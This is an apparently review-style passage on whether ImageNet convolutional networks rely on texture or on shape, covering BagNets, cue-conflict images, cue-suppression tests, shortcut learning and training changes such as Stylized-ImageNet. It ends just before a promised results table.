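An ordinary network can use the same patches as a BagNet, but it can also combine distant parts of the picture. Its accuracy does not measure how much it does so. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared BagNets with four ordinary networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169.

The BagNet paper first compares the networks' class scores, or logits, across pictures. The correlation with VGG-16's logits was 0.88 for BagNet-33 and 0.70 for BagNet-9. The paper notes that this is only a first hint that the networks work alike, since two networks can reach similar scores in different ways. Two good classifiers will agree on most pictures because both are usually right.

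Scrambling pictures with the Gram-matrix method keeps their local features but loses the arrangement. This lowered the accuracy of VGG-16 from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. The result is weaker evidence than it looks that VGG-16 relies little on overall shape, because the method adjusts a picture until its features in a VGG network match those of the original. That gives a VGG classifier an advantage over a person. The same method works poorly with ResNets and DenseNets, for reasons researchers did not fully understand at the time.

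A third test measured whether distant parts of a picture interact. They can't in a BagNet, so if masking a jaguar's muzzle lowers the jaguar logit by 2 and masking a paw lowers it by 1, masking both must lower it by 3, provided the masks are further apart than the width of a patch. In a network that combines the muzzle and the paw, the joint effect could be larger or smaller than the sum. Brendel and Bethge masked patches across about a quarter of each picture, first one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet once the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. The deeper, more accurate networks had stronger interactions.

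They also tested whether the networks depended on the same places in the picture as BagNet-17. They used BagNet-17 to rank small squares by importance and masked the top 100, which cover about 13% of a 224-pixel picture. The average probability of the network's leading category dropped to 15% for VGG-16, 26% for ResNet-50, 33% for DenseNet-169 and 37% for ResNet-152. Masking squares chosen by four standard methods, which rank them using the tested network's own internal values, caused smaller drops. The places that matter to a BagNet therefore also matter to the other networks, but this doesn't show that the networks combine them in the same way. A network that recognises a flamingo by the position of its beak relative to its neck would also do worse with the beak masked.

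Some errors that BagNet-33 and VGG-16 share are more suggestive. Both misclassified a picture with a green blanket, and the patches that misled the BagNet look like guacamole. This is much the same kind of mistake as the one with the jaguar-print sofa.

Brendel and Bethge conclude that many networks trained on ImageNet follow a similar strategy "at least in part", and that VGG-16 is especially close to it. That seems fair for VGG-16, but their interaction and masking results suggest that relations between distant parts matter more in ResNets and DenseNets.

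Doshi and colleagues later tested overall shape more directly. They generated pairs of pictures in which both pictures use the same 16 square patches, arranged differently so that one shows a wolf, for example, and the other an elephant. A network gets credit only if it names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed for about 1.2% of pairs. Because the two pictures contain the same patches, a network cannot tell them apart using only evidence within individual patches.

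BagNet-33 solved 5.5% of the pairs and the two smaller BagNets solved fewer than 3%, which suggests that clues at the seams between patches don't help much. ResNet-50 solved 16.7%, so it can use the arrangement of parts to some extent. But it usually failed, even though it is far more accurate than a BagNet on ordinary photographs. Part of the difficulty may be that the pictures imitate paintings, which are rare in ImageNet. EVA-CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images with accompanying text, solved 77.8%, so the task is possible for a network.

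## Preferring texture and relying on it: how each is measured

BagNets and rearranged patches show how well a network can classify pictures with only part of the usual evidence. To find out what an ordinary network uses in a whole picture, researchers change the picture and record how the answer changes. Some measure cue preference by combining two cues that suggest different labels, as Khurshudov did with the sofa's print and outline, and recording which label the network chooses. Others measure cue reliance by weakening one cue in ordinary pictures and recording how much accuracy the network loses.

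A network can prefer one cue and still rely on the other. Imagine a classifier with three categories and invented numbers:

*z*(jaguar) = 3 × spots + 4 × cat shape

*z*(cougar) = 3 × plain coat + 4 × cat shape

*z*(sofa) = 5 × sofa shape

The network gives a spotted sofa logits of 3 for jaguar, 0 for cougar and 5 for sofa, so it classifies the image as a sofa with a probability of 88%. In this conflict it prefers shape. But if a jaguar is blurred until its coat shows neither spots nor plain fur, jaguar and cougar tie at 4, and the network cannot tell which cat it is. It therefore relies on texture to distinguish the cats, even though it prefers shape on the sofa. The earlier invented network had the opposite combination, since it classified a spotted sofa as a jaguar but still recognised a jaguar without spots.

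### Objects with the surface of something else

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested for texture preference. They filled silhouettes of 20 animals and 20 manufactured objects with the surfaces of other things, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball or a camel with zebra stripes. Then they compared the probabilities that VGG-19 gave to the shape's label and the surface's label.

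The texture label got the higher probability in 23 pictures and the shape label in 17. A split at least that uneven turns up in about four out of ten series of 40 coin tosses, so the pictures show no clear overall preference. The difference between kinds of object was much clearer. The shape label scored higher for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

For most pictures, the network's first answer matched neither the shape nor the texture. It matched the shape five times and the texture four times, and the shape label ranked 209th out of 1,000 on average. People in pilot tests named all the shapes easily. A later paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises the outcome as classification by texture, which is a stronger claim than a split of 23 to 17 supports.

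Baker and colleagues also warned that a network may have usable information about shape that texture outweighs, which they called the latency problem. In their last experiment they therefore removed texture by using only silhouettes. When they scrambled the arrangement of the parts, people's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the small contours and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. This suggested that local shape might matter more to a network than either texture or overall shape.

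### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues ran the test that made "texture bias" a common phrase. They had first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which people recognised far better than networks did. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they might have failed because such images were unfamiliar rather than because they lacked texture. The researchers therefore wanted pictures that looked more or less like photographs but had conflicting shape and texture.

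They made them as follows:

1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six other objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.
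2. They combined an object with a texture by style transfer. This method adjusts an image until its Gram matrices match those of the texture picture, while its deeper features stay close to those of the object photograph.
3. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of these the two categories were the same, so they left those out of the score.

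One image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50's leading answer for it was "Indian elephant", at 64%.

Each network gave probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet labels. According to Tartaglini and colleagues, the researchers averaged the probabilities of the labels in each of the 16 categories, such as "tabby cat" for "cat", and ignored all other labels, so a network's answer was always one of the 16. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise, and had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. The whole study had 97 observers and 48,560 trials across nine experiments, and each person took part in only one. Ten people did the main conflict test.

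The shape-bias score is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape-bias score = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Observer | Shape-bias score |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks favoured texture. AlexNet, the near twin of the CaffeNet that Khurshudov tested, did so least.

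Several controls support the contrast with people. Three other ImageNet networks of very different sizes also favoured texture, as did one trained on Open Images, a separate collection of photographs. Ten more people, told to ignore the textures, answered almost exactly like those given neutral instructions. Another ten, told to ignore the shapes, still chose the shape much of the time. Training also changes the score, which reached 81% for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in random styles.

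Geirhos and colleagues add in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. The score doesn't reflect this difficulty because it leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. When Wolff and Wolff repeated the test with ResNet-50, only 65.8% of the answers matched either cue, and 21.4% of those matched the shape. Across all the images, about 14% of answers matched the shape, 52% matched the texture and 34% matched neither.

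The experiment therefore shows that when ResNet-50 gives one of the two labels for an image of this kind, the label usually matches the texture. This measures the network's preference when the two cues conflict, but not how much worse it would do on an ordinary photograph if the texture were removed.

A texture answer also doesn't rule out an influence from shape. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026), which still uses images of this type, reports that a ResNet-50's texture answers rose from 55% to 70% when the shape came from an unfamiliar category. So the familiar shapes had probably tipped some decisions away from texture.

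### Texture in the background

Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well, and whitening the background is enough to make the same ResNet-50 favour shape. The figures from Wolff and Wolff also cover a version with landscapes behind the objects, and they allow a count of the answers that the score leaves out:

| Version of the images | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape-bias score |
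|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 52% | 34% | 21.4% |
| Landscape as background | 32% | 26% | 41% | 55.2% |
| White background | 44% | 22% | 34% | 66.3% |
| White background, half size | 50% | 7% | 43% | 87.7% |
| White background, quarter size | 38% | 5% | 57% | 89.1% |

With a white background, the network gave the shape label about three times as often as before. The landscape version suggests this increase isn't only because plain white makes an outline stand out. This version is also the closest to Khurshudov's photograph, since a sofa's print stops at the edge of the sofa. For a question about spotted furniture, a score of around 55 or 66% is more informative than the well-known 22%.

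Wolff and Wolff attribute these results to the number of pixels that carry each cue, which fits their experiments on synthetic figures. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on categories that each combined two simple cues, such as a plus sign and a blue circle, then tested it on figures that mixed cues from different categories and counted how often it chose each category. When the cues covered similar areas, they found no general preference for texture, shape or colour.

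A cue's consistency and distinctiveness mattered as well as its size. The networks classified pictures by a blue circle less often if its hue varied from picture to picture or was close to another category's green, or if some of the training pictures lacked the circle. These networks learned only toy categories, so the experiment can't show how much each factor matters in ImageNet, where a large, consistent cue is often a texture.

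Tartaglini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the background with a procedure from child psychology. They gave a network a conflict image and two others, one with the same shape and one with the same texture, and checked which of the two had features more like those of the first. With the original backgrounds, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched by shape in only 2% of trials. With white backgrounds, it matched by shape in slightly more than half, a weaker result than Wolff and Wolff's.

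Even an untrained ResNet-50, with random weights, matched images by shape more often than not under this procedure. Images with the same shape lined up exactly, so overlapping pixels alone could have produced the matches. When the researchers used unfamiliar shapes in random positions, the untrained network fell to about chance but the trained one stayed above it, so training had evidently added some sensitivity to shape.

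Networks can favour texture even on a white background. Geirhos and colleagues also filled silhouettes with textures on white, much as Baker and colleagues had done, and the networks still favoured texture, though less strongly. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that this is because filling a silhouette erases the contours inside the object and can add recognisable parts of another object. Style transfer keeps more of the inner contours, such as a cat's eyes and the line of its jaw, so it gives a network more shape information than a cat silhouette filled with elephant skin.

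The textured backgrounds account for much of the networks' low scores, but they do not obviously explain why people did better, since the ten observers saw the same backgrounds and still scored 95.9%.

### The human score

The answer screen may have encouraged people to choose by shape. Burgert et al. and Tartaglini et al. both point out that its icons showed the categories by their shapes. Someone who recognised both the cat and the elephant skin, but wasn't sure which to report, might have clicked the icon whose shape matched the image. The control in which people tried to ignore shape can't rule this out, because it used the same icons. Replacing the icons with words would be a simple test.

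Another explanation is that people could not make out many of the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture in images from the original set. They named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures, and often disagreed with each other about the textures.

This can explain part of the human score. If people recognised the two cues independently at those rates and chose at random whenever they recognised both, they would name the shape in 62% of the images and the texture in 26%. That would give a shape-bias score of about 71% without any preference. The observed score of 95.9% is well above that, so people probably do prefer shape in these images, but less strongly than the score suggests.

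### Testing each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues also object to the formula. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right scores 80%, and so does one that gets 80% and 20% right, although the second is ten times better at recognising both. When Wolff and Wolff shrank their images from half size to quarter size, the score rose slightly even though the share of shape answers dropped from 50% to 38%.

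Restricting the answers to the test's own categories also hides poor recognition. Across a range of convolutional networks, the top answer from the full list of 1,000 labels matched the shape in 4% of the original images and the texture in 21%. Counting only the test's categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%.

Kim and colleagues therefore made new images that each contain one cue. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral, with 300 photographs of each. For shape, they cut out the object, blurred its surface and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For texture, they rearranged patches from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. The convolutional networks' first answers from the full list were right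 for 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

Better images are only part of the reason for the improvement. The new images also have no competing cue, and each category suits the cue that represents it, so the rise from 4% to 46% doesn't show how much of the earlier failure came from style transfer.

For comparing networks, Kim and colleagues replace accuracy with the mean reciprocal rank. If the right label comes first in the network's ranking, the image earns 1 point. Second place earns 1/2, fourth place 1/4, and so on. Three images with the right label in first, second and fourth place would average (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.58. The researchers report this average separately for shape and texture, and also the shape average as a share of the two combined:

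| Network | Shape | Texture | Shape share, new images | Shape-bias score, original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 23% | 6% |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 | 39% | 26% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 45% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% | 22% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 55% | 29% |

BagNet-33 is a useful check because a network limited to small patches should do badly with outlines, and it does. ResNet-50 recognises the two kinds of image about equally well. AlexNet scores higher than VGG-16 on the original images but recognises fewer shapes when they appear alone. The original score also varies for reasons unrelated to the images, since Geirhos and colleagues had measured 42.9% for their copy of AlexNet.

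Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 with different training and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to recognise both shape and texture better, so shape did not improve at the expense of texture. They found more of a trade-off among convolutional designs. Networks whose final features draw on a larger area of the picture did better with shapes, and those whose features draw on a smaller area did better with textures.

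Kim and colleagues are less convincing when they treat disagreement with the older test as proof that it is wrong. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand tiny pixel changes chosen to cause errors. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 74% on the original conflict images but averaged only 0.43 for shape and 0.50 for texture on the new images, both lower than the standard network's averages. Kim and colleagues did not expect adversarial training to change the preference, so they count the 74% as evidence against the older test. But a network could become worse at recognising isolated outlines and still follow shape more often when shape and texture conflict. The new images contain no conflicts, so they can't show which cue the network would follow.

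The choice of categories also limits the results. When the researchers used categories without a distinctive shape or texture, the expected effects of training were no longer statistically significant. Their test is good evidence that a network can recognise an hourglass from its contours or a strawberry from its surface, but it doesn't show how much the network depends on shape or texture in a photograph that has both.

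### Taking cues away

Burgert and colleagues tested that dependence directly. They took 50 photographs for each of the 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time:

- For overall and local shape, they used the 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 shuffles.
- For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fine variation but preserves most strong edges.
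- For colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people did the same task with brief exposures. Each saw only one version of a photograph, and the answer buttons showed words in alphabetical order instead of icons, along with a "not clear" button. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained:

| Observer | Overall shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
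|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without much of the texture and 83% without the overall shape, but only 28% when local shape was broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, came closest to people.

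This result is consistent with the cue-conflict scores, since a network can follow texture when cues conflict and still classify images without it when everything else is intact. But it undercuts the inference, made by many readers of the earlier experiment, that a network that prefers texture also relies on it.

Some of the figures depend on how the researchers set up the comparison. They counted a network's answer as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%, a requirement that didn't apply to people. Under the usual rule, which takes the most probable category as the answer, ResNet-50's accuracy with weakened local shape was 36%, still far below its accuracy in the other conditions.

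The 16 broad categories also make texture less important, because a network that confuses one breed of dog with another still gets "dog" right. When Burgert and colleagues used all 1,000 ImageNet categories, ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy after the texture filter and 24% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. The loss from the texture filter was therefore more than a third, up from a fifth with 16 categories. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories, with zebras, spider's webs and stone walls among the exceptions. The 1,000-category result is more relevant to telling a jaguar from a leopard.

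Shuffling disturbs shape, but it also creates straight edges where the pieces meet. As a control, the researchers drew such edges onto unshuffled pictures. With an 8 by 8 grid, the edges alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54%, while shuffling reduced it to 7%. The false edges therefore explain a good part of the loss, but not all of it.

The seams break up patches of texture as well. After the 6 by 6 shuffle, only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel windows in the picture lie entirely within one 37-pixel piece, and the rest span two or more. Even a BagNet-33, which never uses the overall arrangement, would get mostly damaged patches. A large loss of accuracy from this shuffle shows that a network needs intact detail at a scale of a few dozen pixels. Whether that detail counts as local shape or texture depends on the picture and the definition.

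### Matching the damage

The texture filter was milder than the shuffle. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter left about half of the fine variation, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure. A treatment that destroys more of what distinguishes a cat from a truck will lower accuracy more, even in a network that uses both cues equally.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, make this objection and propose a common scale for the damage. They argue that measures of edges and fine variation can't provide one because they don't track how recognisable an object is. For example, moving a picture five pixels sideways greatly lowers its score for preserved shape but leaves the object as easy to recognise as before.

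Their scale, the Semantic Degradation Index, measures how well the categories stay apart from each other. They compute it in four steps:

1. They describe each undamaged picture with a long list of numbers for the strength of coarse and fine patterns, in the whole picture and in smaller regions of it. They use fixed mathematical formulas for this, not a trained network.
2. They find the combinations of these numbers, at most 15, that best separate the 16 categories.
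3. They divide the spread between categories, *S*(between), by the spread within them, *S*(within), to get the separability *J*.
4. They process the damaged pictures in exactly the same way and compare the two values of *J*.

The index is

SDI = 1 − *J*(damaged) / *J*(undamaged).

In an invented case with one combination and two pictures per category, the undamaged cats are at 1 and 3 and the trucks at 7 and 9, so the category averages are 2 and 8 and the overall average is 5. The spread between categories is the sum of the squared distances from each picture's category average to the overall average, or 4 × 3² = 36. The spread within categories is the sum of the squared distances from each picture to its own category average, or 4 × 1² = 4. So *J* is 36/4 = 9. Suppose that blurring moves the cats to 2 and 4 and the trucks to 6 and 8. The category averages become 3 and 7, the spread between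 categories falls to 4 × 2² = 16, and the spread within them stays at 4, so *J* is 16/4 = 4. The index is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56.

Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to weaken texture and grid distortion to weaken shape. Grid distortion stretches and squeezes the picture without leaving seams. They applied both at many strengths and plotted each network's remaining accuracy against the index. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. The researchers conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, at least under these two treatments.

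The objection to unequal damage is sound, but matching the damage may not be what reversed the result. Without matching, at one fixed setting of each treatment, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Only EfficientNet lost slightly more from distortion. Jiang and colleagues had replaced both of the earlier study's main treatments, so the new treatments could account for much of the difference. The change from shuffling to stretching may matter most, since Burgert and colleagues reported similar patterns when they used Gaussian blur themselves.

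Blur is also a poor way to isolate texture, because it averages across edges and so softens contours along with surface patterns. It preserved only 57% of the edge structure, measured by how well the brightness changes in the blurred picture match those in the original, compared with about 86% for the bilateral filter in the earlier study. A jaguar's whiskers and the rim of its ear fade along with its rosettes, while stretching bends the ear without erasing it. The comparison between blurring and stretching is therefore partly between losing small details of every kind and keeping them in the wrong places.

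The index has weaknesses too. Two treatments with the same value do equal damage to the information in the hand-made description, but a trained network may use other information. Jiang and colleagues also fitted the separating combinations to the same 800 pictures they used to calculate the undamaged *J*, with up to 512 numbers per picture. A fit with so much freedom can pick up chance patterns in those pictures, and the index then partly measures how easily a treatment disturbs those patterns. Three other measures of separability gave broadly similar trends, but they would not reveal this problem if they used the same fitted description. The researchers limit their conclusions to the treatments, networks, pictures and description they used.

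People's accuracy is another rough measure of how much each change damages an image. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, people lost about 24% of their accuracy from the 6 by 6 shuffle but only 2% from the texture filter, so the shuffle probably removed more useful information. The standard ResNet-50 lost about three times as much as people from that shuffle, five times as much from the 3 by 3 shuffle and ten times as much from the texture filter. Relative to people, then, its need for texture was the most unusual, although disrupting local shape caused its largest loss. The ratio for texture is imprecise because people made so few errors, and people may need texture less than a good classifier would.

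Both suppression studies are compatible with the narrower claim that standard convolutional networks depend more on intact small-scale detail than on the correct overall layout. Shuffling an image in small pieces and blurring it both damage this detail, and they reduce accuracy more than shuffling in large pieces or stretching, which preserve more of it. It is still unclear whether the essential detail is mainly surface pattern or small contours. A useful next step would be to fit a damage index on separate pictures and apply it to the original shuffle and bilateral filter, to see whether matching alone changes the ranking.

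## Why training favours surface pattern, and what changes that

When an object's surface and shape conflict, ImageNet networks tend to name the surface. Nobody programs them to do this, so the tendency must come from the photographs, the way training alters them, the task or the design of the network. Researchers have tried changing each of these.

### Six errors in a thousand photographs

Khurshudov starts his explanation with an imaginary collection of 99 leopards and one sofa. A program that always answers "leopard" is wrong only 1% of the time, so learning to recognise sofas would barely improve its accuracy. ImageNet has plenty of photographs of studio couches, but sofas in a big-cat print are rare, so the argument still applies to them.

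Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of spotted cats and 500 of sofas. Spots are visible in 495 of the cat photographs and on one sofa. A rule that answers "cat" whenever there are spots and "sofa" otherwise is right 99.4% of the time. It makes six errors, on the five cats whose spots don't show and the one spotted sofa.

A rule based on the cat's body would probably do worse than the pattern rule. As Khurshudov points out, a cat can show its face and all its paws in one photograph and only its back and a curled tail in the next. If the body were recognisable in 450 of the 500 cat photographs, a body rule would make at least 50 errors. Adding the body rule to the pattern rule could correct at most six errors.

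Training lowers a quantity called the loss, rather than the number of errors itself. The loss for each photograph is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. If the network starts by giving each label a probability of 50%, the average loss is 0.69. A network that uses only the pattern does best by giving "cat" a probability of 495/496, or 99.8%, when there are spots, and 5/504, or 1%, when there are none. The average loss is then 0.035, which is 95% lower than at the start.

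Each photograph pushes up the logit of its correct label in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives that label. For a cat with visible spots, 1 − *p* falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.002 once the network has learned the pattern, so the push is about 250 times weaker. The 495 photographs contain plenty of heads, legs and tails, but they now do little to train the network to recognise them. More than 80% of the remaining loss comes from the six exceptions, and a network with millions of parameters may memorise those instead of learning shape.

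This arithmetic assumes that the network learns the pattern before the body. If it learned to recognise bodies first, training would teach it less about spots. So we also need to explain why the pattern comes first.

### Predictive cues and available cues

A cue is predictive if it reliably indicates the right label in the training data, and available if the network can easily extract it from the image. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varied predictivity and availability separately.

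The researchers generated artificial examples with two classes and two cues. Each cue was a number that tended to be positive for one class and negative for the other. Its predictivity was the share of examples in which its sign gave the right class. They multiplied each number by a fixed factor, spread it over 100 input values and added the two results. A larger factor makes a cue more available but no more informative, just as a length is the same in millimetres as in metres. An ideal classifier would therefore ignore the factors, and they measured how far a trained network departed from that ideal.

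When both cues were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they preferred the more available cue even when it was less predictive. The effect was stronger in networks with more layers and when the more predictive cue had passed through extra scrambling steps that the network had to undo. A cat's overall shape is arguably a cue of this kind, since a network has to detect the parts before it can register how they fit together.

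The researchers also derived the effect mathematically for a simplified network. If *a* is a cue's availability factor and *μ* is the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations, the network favours the cue with the larger product *a* × *μ*. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a *μ* of 1.28, and 80% to 0.84. The network therefore favours the less predictive cue once that cue is more than 1.28/0.84, or about 1.5, times as available as the other. This bias disappears in a network without nonlinear steps, such as setting negative values to zero. The derivation assumes a very wide network with two layers and uses several approximations, so 1.5 is not a threshold to expect in practice.

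In images, a feature's availability can depend on its size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, and an 18-layer ResNet favoured the larger figure. Wolff and Wolff had already found that classifiers prefer cues that cover more pixels. Hermann and colleagues showed that this preference persisted even when the larger figure predicted the class less reliably than the smaller one.

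A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the true label are harder to separate outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how closely a shortcut correlated with the true label and found that its measured availability rose with the correlation. A jaguar's coat has both properties. It almost always indicates a big cat, and it covers most of the animal with a small, repeated pattern that a network can detect in its early layers.

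### Crops, blur and colour

Most training procedures use augmentation, which means altering each photograph at random before passing it to the network. One standard alteration is the random crop, which keeps between 8% and 100% of the picture and resizes that part to the network's input size. An 8% crop of a jaguar photograph may contain only spots, but it is still labelled "jaguar".

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith suspected that such crops make shape a less reliable cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, they compared random crops with crops from the centre of each photograph, using the shape-bias score on the images from Geirhos and colleagues:

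| Network | Score, random crops | Score, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Centre crops raised every network's score but lowered its accuracy by three to nine percentage points. Using them instead of random crops also makes the training set less varied.

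The researchers then tried alterations that make the surface less dependable. They applied each one to half of the training photographs for a ResNet-50. Gaussian noise, which adds random speckle, raised the score from 19.5% to 30.7%. Colour distortion raised it to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Combining the alterations had a larger effect. Each row of this table adds one change to the row above:

| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape-bias score | ImageNet accuracy |
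|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations to 75% of photographs | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

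The share of answers that match either shape or texture stays close to 60% throughout, so the score rises because shape answers replace texture answers.

This probably works because it makes the pattern rule less accurate. In the invented counts, if blur hid the coat in another 100 of the cat photographs, the rule would make 106 errors instead of six, and training would put more pressure on the network to learn something else. The first two alterations did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. The full set lowered it by 5.5 percentage points but raised accuracy on drawn sketches of the ImageNet categories from 22.4% to 30.5%.

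Turning photographs by 90, 180 or 270 degrees left the score unchanged, at 19.4%. This counts slightly against Khurshudov's point about poses, because turning an object varies its outline but leaves its texture much the same, and so might be expected to strengthen the preference for texture. But rotating a picture changes an outline far less than a cat curling up does. The filled silhouettes of Baker and colleagues fit his point better, since the shape label did much worse for animals than for manufactured objects. However, animals also tend to have more distinctive surfaces, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pose either.

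### The design of the network and its task

Khurshudov also blamed convolution itself, because small filters respond to spots wherever they are. If convolution prevented a network from learning shape, the network should fail even when only shape gives the right answer. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested this by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on conflict images, with shape as the correct label in some runs and texture in others.

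Their clearest test used Navon figures, in which many copies of one letter form a larger letter. The large letter counted as the shape and the small ones as the texture. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training. Convolutional networks can therefore learn an overall arrangement. The experiment doesn't show which cue a network would use if both indicated the right label, as they usually do in ImageNet.

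Changing the network's design had fairly small effects. The researchers tested a version of ResNet-50 that replaces every convolution with local attention, in which each position weighs information from its neighbours according to their content. It scored 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%.

The training task mattered more, though part of its effect came from altering the training images. A ResNet-50 trained to predict how far a picture had been rotated, then given a new final layer to classify objects, scored 32.3%, against 21.9% for one trained on labels throughout. The difference came mainly from fewer texture answers, 29.8% compared with 48.2%, while shape answers were only slightly more common, at 14.2% compared with 13.5%. Another method, SimCLR, trains a network to produce similar features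 for two altered versions of the same photograph. A network trained this way scored 37.0%, but one trained on labels with the same alterations scored 40.4%, so the alterations probably account for most of the gain.

A later result also points to the ImageNet task as a cause. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that a large vision transformer trained on captioned pictures scored 59.8%, but only 32.1% after further training on ImageNet, with no change to its design. One plausible reason is that attending to coats helps a model tell apart ImageNet's many breeds of dog and kinds of cat.

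### Photographs repainted in the style of paintings

Blur and noise make texture harder to extract, but Geirhos and colleagues went further and made it uninformative. They created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. One jaguar might get the brushwork of a seascape and the next that of a portrait, so texture no longer indicates the label.

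The repainting method, AdaIN, works on the feature maps of a trained network. In each map, it replaces the average and the spread of the values with those from the painting. Suppose a map has the values 1 and 3, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the painting's map has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. The new values are 10 − 4 = 6 and 10 + 4 = 14. The higher value stays in the same place, which helps preserve the layout, while the overall strength of each feature comes from the painting. Another network then turns the altered maps back into a picture. The conflict images came from the slower method based on Gram matrices, so a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet could not do well on them just by getting used to AdaIN.

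BagNets, which use only small patches, provide a check on whether the repainting removed useful local information. The figures are top-5 accuracies:

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized | Trained on Stylized, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% | 16.4% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 48.9% | 4.2% | 53.0% |
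| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 29.3% | 2.5% | 32.6% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 10.0% | 1.4% | 10.9% |

When a network is limited to patches 9 pixels wide, its accuracy drops from 70% on ordinary photographs to 10% on repainted ones, so the repainting removed most of the local information. ResNet-50's accuracy drops much less because it can combine information from distant parts of the picture. Training ResNet-50 on repainted photographs also helps it classify ordinary ones far more than training on ordinary photographs helps it classify repainted ones.

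ResNet-50's shape-bias score on the conflict images rose from 22% to 81%. The network's design was unchanged, so this is strong evidence that its usual preference for texture comes from what it learns on ImageNet.

Geirhos and colleagues also tried combining the two collections. They tested the resulting networks on object detection, which requires drawing a box around each object, and on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of damage such as noise, blur, snow and compression. A lower corruption error is better:

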